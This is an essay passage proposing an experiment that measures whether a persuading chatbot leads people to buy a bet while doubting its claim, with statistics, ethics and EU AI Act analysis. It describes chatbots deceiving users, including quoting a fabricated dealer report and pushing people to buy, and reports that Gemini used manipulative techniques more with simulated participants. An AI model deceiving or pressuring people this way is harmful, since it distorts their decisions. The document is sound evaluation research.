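On the last day, participants also had to give alternative uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. In this task, people can doubt a suggestion whatever they think of the AI, because they can see for themselves that it won't work. But a person who submits an impossible use may have missed the problem, or may have noticed it and not bothered to think of something better. A count of accepted suggestions can't distinguish these cases unless the researchers also asked participants whether each use would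 work.

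## How to test for acceptance despite doubt

None of the AI experiments described so far both let people act against their stated beliefs and reported how many did. The hypothetical experiment below would do both, and most of its parts address a weakness in one of the real experiments.

### A bet on a toy train

Suppose an auction house sold a 1950s toy train last year, and the claim is that it fetched more than £100. The researchers know from the auction records whether it did, but the participants don't. Each participant gets a £2 bonus and can spend 20p of it on a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. A chatbot argues that the claim is true and recommends buying the ticket.

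Everyone gets this offer, whatever they believe, so someone who thinks the train probably sold for £40 can still buy a ticket. By contrast, Akbulut and colleagues offered people only actions that matched their final position, which meant nobody could act against it.

The control group gets the same offer and also talks to the chatbot, which only describes the train and explains how the ticket works. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group hadn't discussed the cause. Because this control group has heard about the train and the ticket, any difference in purchases must come from the chatbot's arguments and recommendation, or from chance.

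The test uses real money, because participants who suspect that no money will change hands can accept or refuse at no cost. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the charities were fictitious, and participants couldn't check because they weren't allowed to leave the browser window. The toy train researchers can promise to publish the auction record afterwards and then pay out on the tickets.

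A buyer gains 80p if the claim is true and loses 20p if it is false, so by the earlier formula the break-even probability is 20%. The researchers couldn't calculate this figure exactly for a supplement, as they can here, because they don't know how much each buyer values a good night's sleep.

### Three answers in random order

After the conversation, participants estimate the chance that the claim is true, from 0% to 100%. They also rate the chatbot's accuracy and honesty, and decide whether to buy a ticket. Unlike the confidence slider in the quiz by Jones and colleagues, these questions let a participant give the claim a 15% chance of being true and still buy a ticket.

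People who have just given a probability of 15% may feel foolish buying a ticket, and people who have just bought one may raise their estimate to justify the purchase. The researchers should therefore randomise the order of the three questions for each participant. If 50% of those who choose first buy a ticket, but only 42% of those who state a probability first do, then asking for the probability first deterred about eight people in 100. Randomising reveals these pressures but doesn't remove them. Both tend to hide people who act despite doubt, so the experiment will probably undercount them.

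Researchers should also record the probability and the choice close together in time. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people discuss statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 and rate their agreement after each of its messages. Of the 84 people they sorted by how their ratings changed, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed. Someone in the second group might buy a ticket when he is nearly convinced and state a low probability ten minutes later. Researchers would then wrongly record that he acted despite doubt.

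Asking after every message would record the peak, but Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and may encourage them to settle on one answer.

The researchers also need to know who doubted the claim at the start. Asking only about the train would draw attention to it, so participants first estimate the chances for ten auction lots, and only the train comes up again later.

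### Price, privacy and second thoughts

Some participants buy the ticket because it is a good bet, even though they think the claim is probably false. To identify them, the researchers can randomly vary the price. The ticket pays £1 if the claim is true, so at 20p it is a good bet for anyone who gives the claim more than a 20% chance. A participant who gives it a 30% chance and is betting sensibly will buy at 20p but not at 40p. The price will probably matter less to someone who buys because refusing feels awkward.

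To reduce that awkwardness, the participant chooses after the chat has closed, on a page the chatbot can't read, where accepting and refusing each take one click. The researchers can tell a random subset of participants that the chatbot will see their decision and reply to it. If doubters in that group buy more often, social pressure explains part of the result. Sah and colleagues found such pressure with human advisers, but it is still unclear whether people feel it from a chatbot.

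A week later, before anyone has learned the train's sale price, buyers get an email offering their money back. They also state the probability again. Someone who made a sensible bet at 20p and still gives the claim a 30% chance has no reason to return the ticket, but someone who bought on a hunch or felt pressed may want a refund. The control group gets the same email, because any invitation to reconsider will lead some people to change their minds.

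### Eight versions of the suggestion

Researchers can vary the source, wording and truth of the claim at the same time. Two options for each give eight versions of the conversation.

To vary the source, the researchers have the chatbot tell half of the participants that its operator earns 5p for every ticket it sells, and they pay the operator so that this is true. Disclosure doesn't always lower trust, so they check the trust ratings to see whether it did. If trust falls and purchases rise, the panhandler effect described earlier may extend to chatbots.

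The chatbot gives everyone the same facts about the train, but presents them plainly to some people and vividly to others, for example by describing collectors crowding round the display case. If vivid wording leaves people with a hunch that they keep following even after they recognise it as unfounded, more doubters should buy the train after the vivid version than after the plain one.

Half of the participants discuss a train that sold for more than £100, so the claim is true, and the other half discuss one that didn't, so the claim is false. Under the definition Raees and Papangelis use, people rely on an AI appropriately when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference. If the chatbot raised purchases among doubters by 12 percentage points when the claim was true and by 4 when it was false, the doubters would be responding to something in the arguments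 that tends to accompany true claims. Equal increases would suggest that their purchases had little to do with whether the chatbot was right.

These versions create doubt about the source and the claim, but no participant knows that any of the material is fabricated. To test whether people accept a suggestion despite knowing this, the researchers could have the chatbot quote an invented report from a dealer, then tell some participants before they choose that the report doesn't exist. They would count only people who say afterwards that the report is definitely fake, not those who say "maybe".

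### Seventeen points, eight of them from doubters

Suppose 1,000 people talk to the persuading chatbot and 1,000 are in the control group, all with a ticket price of 20p. A believer is anyone who gives the claim at least a 50% chance, and everyone else is a doubter.

| | Persuading AI | Control | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe and buy | 300 | 210 | +9 |
| Doubt and buy | 150 | 70 | +8 |
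| Believe and don't buy | 100 | 90 | +1 |
| Doubt and don't buy | 450 | 630 | −18 |

The AI raises the share of people who buy from 28% to 45%, an increase of 17 percentage points. Nine of those points come from people who believe the claim and eight from people who buy while doubting it. With groups this large, the margin of error around the eight-point estimate gives a range of about 5 to 11 points. The share of people who believe the claim, whether or not they buy, rises from 30% to 40%.

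Comparing only the doubters may seem more natural. In the AI group, 150 of 600 doubters (25%) bought a ticket, compared with 70 of 700 (10%) in the control group. The AI seems to have made doubters two and a half times as likely to buy.

This comparison is misleading because the AI also changed who was still a doubter. Random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 alike, but the 600 doubters remained unconvinced after hearing the AI's case, while the 700 never heard it. Suppose a different AI's only effect is to convince 350 people who would otherwise have doubted the claim, and none of them buys a ticket either way. The 70 doubting buyers are now among 350 doubters instead of 700, so the rate doubles from 10% to 20% even though the AI sold no extra tickets. Doubting buyers are still 7% of all 1,000 people.

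As with the petitions, the researchers can safely compare only people who doubted the claim before the conversation, as long as the denominator includes all of them, even those the AI later convinced.

### What happened to any one buyer

The eight points are a net figure. Without the persuading AI, about 70 of the 1,000 people who talked to it would have doubted the claim and bought a ticket anyway. If all 70 are among the 150 who did so, the AI added the other 80. But the AI may have convinced some of the 70 that the claim was true, or put them off buying. In that case, the AI added more than 80 of the 150 doubting buyers, and possibly all of them.

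A net figure can fall even when the AI pressures people. Suppose it convinces 50 of the 70 people who would have bought tickets despite their doubts without the AI, and pressures 20 others into buying while they still doubt. The number of doubting buyers drops from 70 to 40, although the AI caused 20 people to buy against their own judgement.

The persuading AI may also make some people doubt the claim without changing their decision to buy. A woman who would have believed the claim and bought a ticket after the neutral chat might find the persuading AI so pushy that she starts to doubt the claim, yet still buy the ticket. The researchers would count her as a doubting buyer, even though the AI changed only her belief. Because they see each person in only one group, they can't tell which buyers are like her or whether any particular buyer would have bought without the AI.

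### Buyers who only look like doubters

Some people in the "doubt and buy" row may not belong there, or may have ordinary reasons for buying. They may, for example, have rated the probability carelessly. Suppose every buyer in both groups believes the claim, but a quarter of them put the slider on the wrong side of 50%. The control group would then seem to have 70 doubting buyers, as in the table, and the AI group would seem to have about 112, because it has more buyers. Careless ratings would therefore produce a difference of about four points, half of the effect in the example, even though no one bought despite doubt.

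Participants can answer the question twice, first as a percentage and later as the number of similar trains out of 20 that they would expect to fetch more than £100. Researchers can then count only the people whose answers fall below half both times. They should also repeat the analysis with stricter cutoffs, since a persuading AI may leave many people at 45% or 55%, where a small error in their answer puts them in the wrong row.

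Other participants may believe the claim but hide it, perhaps because they don't want to seem gullible about AI. Paying them for accurate probabilities gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose a participant states a probability r, written as a fraction, and receives £1 minus the square of his error. If the claim is true, his error is 1 − r, and if it is false, his error is r. If his real belief is p, his expected payment is:

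£1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

A participant's expected payment is highest when the probability they report, r, equals the probability they believe, p. Someone who thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true can expect 76 pence if they report 60%, but only 60 pence if they report 20% to look sceptical.

A cautious person who also holds a ticket could use this payment to insure it by pretending to doubt the claim, because the ticket pays if the claim is true and a low stated probability pays if it is false. To prevent this, the researchers should tell everyone in advance that they will settle only one of the two, chosen by a coin toss.

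Some people will buy tickets to please the researchers. The ticket's cost and the privacy of the choice both discourage this, and the control group's purchases include those by people who accept any offer in an experiment. But participants can infer from the AI's recommendation what the researchers might be hoping for, and the control group gets no such hint. The researchers can tell one random subset of participants that they expect people to buy, and another that they expect people to refuse. If even these open hints barely change the number of tickets sold, participants' guesses about the study's purpose probably don't explain an eight-point effect.

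Some of the remaining doubters are making a reasonable bet. Suppose 90 of the 150 doubting buyers in the AI group gave the claim a chance between 20% and 50%, and 60 gave it less than 20%. In the control group, 50 buyers fall in the higher range and 20 in the lower. Four of the eight points then come from people for whom the ticket was worth its price, and four from people who could expect to lose money. Only the second four need another explanation, such as awkwardness, a hunch or not bothering to think about it. Some buyers may also enjoy betting. The control group should contain about as many people who do, but the AI could still have made this bet seem more fun.

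### How many participants

The experiment has 1,000 people per group, which is more than it needs to detect an eight-point rise. Researchers need about 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 370 per group to detect the rise from 2% to 6% among people who can expect to lose money, and about 2,900 per group to detect a two-point rise from 7% to 9%.

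Comparing two versions of the AI takes more people than comparing an AI's suggestion with no suggestion, because two persuasive conversations usually differ less. If one version produces 15% doubting buyers and another 11%, researchers need about 1,100 people per version to detect the difference. Varying the source, wording and truth together reduces the total needed, because each person counts in all three comparisons. With 500 people in each of the eight versions, 2,000 hear about the commission and 2,000 don't, enough to detect a difference of about three points. A control group of 1,000 brings the total to 5,000. The two petition studies by Hackenburg and colleagues collected 8,000 and 9,950 responses, and in the second, the effects of eight strategies on signing differed by no more than 7.5 points.

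Testing how factors combine requires much larger samples. For example, testing whether the commission matters more when the wording is vivid takes about four times as many people as testing whether it matters at all, if the two differences are the same size. Each additional price also splits the sample into smaller groups, so the researchers might use two prices instead of four.

### Keeping the harm small

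If the evaluation works, some participants will lose money because a chatbot misled them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in experiments on people is indefensible, so they used small, apparent losses as an indicator of larger risks. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and in writing, and participants had to complete a quiz to show they had understood. An internal Google DeepMind review board chaired by independent academics supervised the research.

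In the toy train experiment, participants can lose at most the price of a ticket, which the researchers can refund after the follow-up. They can't announce the refund in advance, because then the ticket would cost nothing. Regular participants in online studies may come to expect refunds anyway. That is a reason not to refund losses of a few pence, and to tell people beforehand that they might lose part of their bonus.

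Correcting a false belief may not undo it, as the deepfake experiments suggest, so the false claims should be ones that do no damage if participants keep believing them. Wrongly believing for years that a toy train sold for £120 does very little harm, but someone who believes a false claim that a herb cures insomnia might stop taking a medicine that works.

These precautions limit what the evaluation can show. A person who spends 20p against his better judgement might never spend £2,000 that way, because the larger sum would make him stop and check. Researchers could test this with sums large enough to harm participants financially, but they have to avoid causing that harm.

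A company could instead test its chatbot on live customers, but getting their consent would be a problem. Under the EU's AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), informed consent to testing in real-world conditions requires people to agree after learning about all aspects of the test that are relevant to their decision to take part. Customers probably could not give such consent if the company hid that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

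### Letting an AI play the participants

Simulated participants would avoid these ethical problems and cost far less. Moore and colleagues tested how well three kinds of simulated participant stand in for people. The first was a language model, the second was a language model given a description of how beliefs about the topic were connected, and the third was built around a network of such beliefs. For the statement about social media, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. In the third kind, a language model picks out the separate arguments in each message from the persuader, a formula raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs those arguments bear on, and a language model writes a reply.

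In one test, the persuader gave no arguments and only repeated in every turn that the statement was true, or that it was false. On a 100-point scale, the beliefs of the two ordinary simulators moved about 8 and 10 points more after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In a conversation about internet censorship, one of them moved 89 points after repetition and less than one point after GPT-5's arguments. The simulator built on a belief network moved about 7 points less after repetition than after arguments.

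The choice of simulator also changed which persuader seemed best. Moore and colleagues ranked five recent AI models and the bare repetition by how far each moved the simulated participants. Repetition came first with one ordinary simulator and second with the other, but last with the belief network. A developer who used an ordinary simulator to find its most persuasive model could pick the wrong one.

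Moore and colleagues assume that people would resist bare repetition, but they didn't test this. In quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, one-line hints influenced students less than conversations did, which gives the assumption some support.

Two other checks show how hard it is to validate a simulator. In the first, another language model read transcripts that included participants' belief ratings and rated how human the participants seemed. It gave the belief network 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary simulators about 64. Because it rated the belief network about as human as real people, its scores can't show how the two still differ. In the second, the researchers compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. All three simulators had average errors between 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this check barely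 distinguished the simulators that gave way to bare repetition from the one that didn't.

Simulated participants can also change how the AI under test behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from people.

None of these simulators had to decide whether to act, and predicting belief and action separately would not show how many people act despite doubt. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that, after talking to the AI, 40% of people will believe the claim about the train and 45% will buy a ticket. The share who buy while doubting the claim could be anywhere from 5%, if every believer buys, to 45%, if no believer does.

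To validate a simulator for this purpose, researchers would need to run the experiment on people first. They could tune the simulator on some versions of the conversation and check whether it predicts all four rows of the table for the others. It should also respond to prices, privacy and the commission as people do, and rank AI models in the same order. A language model has no bonus to lose and may not write as though refusing were awkward, so there is little reason to expect it to predict doubting buyers' choices accurately without data from people. The researchers would also have to repeat the check for new persuading models, which may use arguments that the earlier tests didn't include.

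Asking onlookers how persuasive a conversation seems is another easy substitute with a similar weakness. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine AI debaters, then asked 3,234 people to compare excerpts. The AI debaters took the top nine places. But when software decided the winners by formal rules of argument, such as whether a debater had conceded or withdrawn a claim, the AI debaters did substantially worse and the students were competitive. The onlookers also agreed with each other only weakly (0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Neither method measures whether anyone accepted a suggestion.

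### Comparing the results with European law

One of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that all these conditions must be met, so this ban doesn't cover a very persuasive chatbot that meets only some of them.

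The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, defines harmful manipulation more broadly. It refers to the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a change in belief can be enough to qualify.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Code of practice | Toy train experiment |
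|---|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions | Required | Enough without changed beliefs | 17 points more buyers |
| Changed beliefs | Not required | Enough without changed decisions | 10 points more believers |
| Technique | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Needs a separate analysis of the transcripts |
| Harm | Significant, caused or reasonably likely | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | At most the price of a ticket |

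The 17 points are the best match for Article 5 because they estimate how many more people bought a ticket than would have without the AI's suggestion. Under the law, it doesn't matter whether those people believed the claim. A chatbot that deceived people into believing the train was valuable could impair their decisions as much as one that pressed doubters into buying.

The eight points don't establish impairment either. A woman who gives the claim a 30% chance and pays 20p has made a reasonable decision given what she believes, although the AI may have deceived her into thinking the chance was that high. Someone who gives it 5% and pays 20p because he can't bring himself to refuse is closer to what Article 5 describes. Separating buyers by break-even probability is therefore more useful to a court or regulator than a single count of doubting buyers, but it still can't show what the buyers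 were thinking.

The experiment provides the least evidence about harm. In the Act's preamble, the European Commission describes significant harm as having sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and losing 20p plainly doesn't meet that description. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Commission accepts that a distorting effect on behaviour need only be likely or capable of occurring. A harmless experiment might therefore help to show that a system can distort decisions, but evidence that those decisions would cause significant harm would have to come from elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals can amount to large-scale harm to a society, which is closer to the code's focus on large populations.

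Point (b) of Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. An experiment on healthy adults who do online surveys provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could exploit a lonely 85-year-old, and recruiting vulnerable people to see whether they lose money would be much harder to justify.

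The code also requires developers to test a model with at least the skill of people who might misuse it, so one bland instruction to sell tickets isn't enough. The evaluations must also have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Random assignment provides much of the internal validity, and publishing the materials and data helps with reproducibility. External validity, meaning that the results hold outside the experiment, is the hardest to establish with a bet on a toy train. Developers could repeat the experiment with products, petitions and investments, and see whether the same models lead doubters to act in each. Between full assessments, the code allows lighter checks, including automated ones, that don't have to meet these standards. Simulated participants could be useful there, as long as developers don't take a low score as proof that people would refuse.
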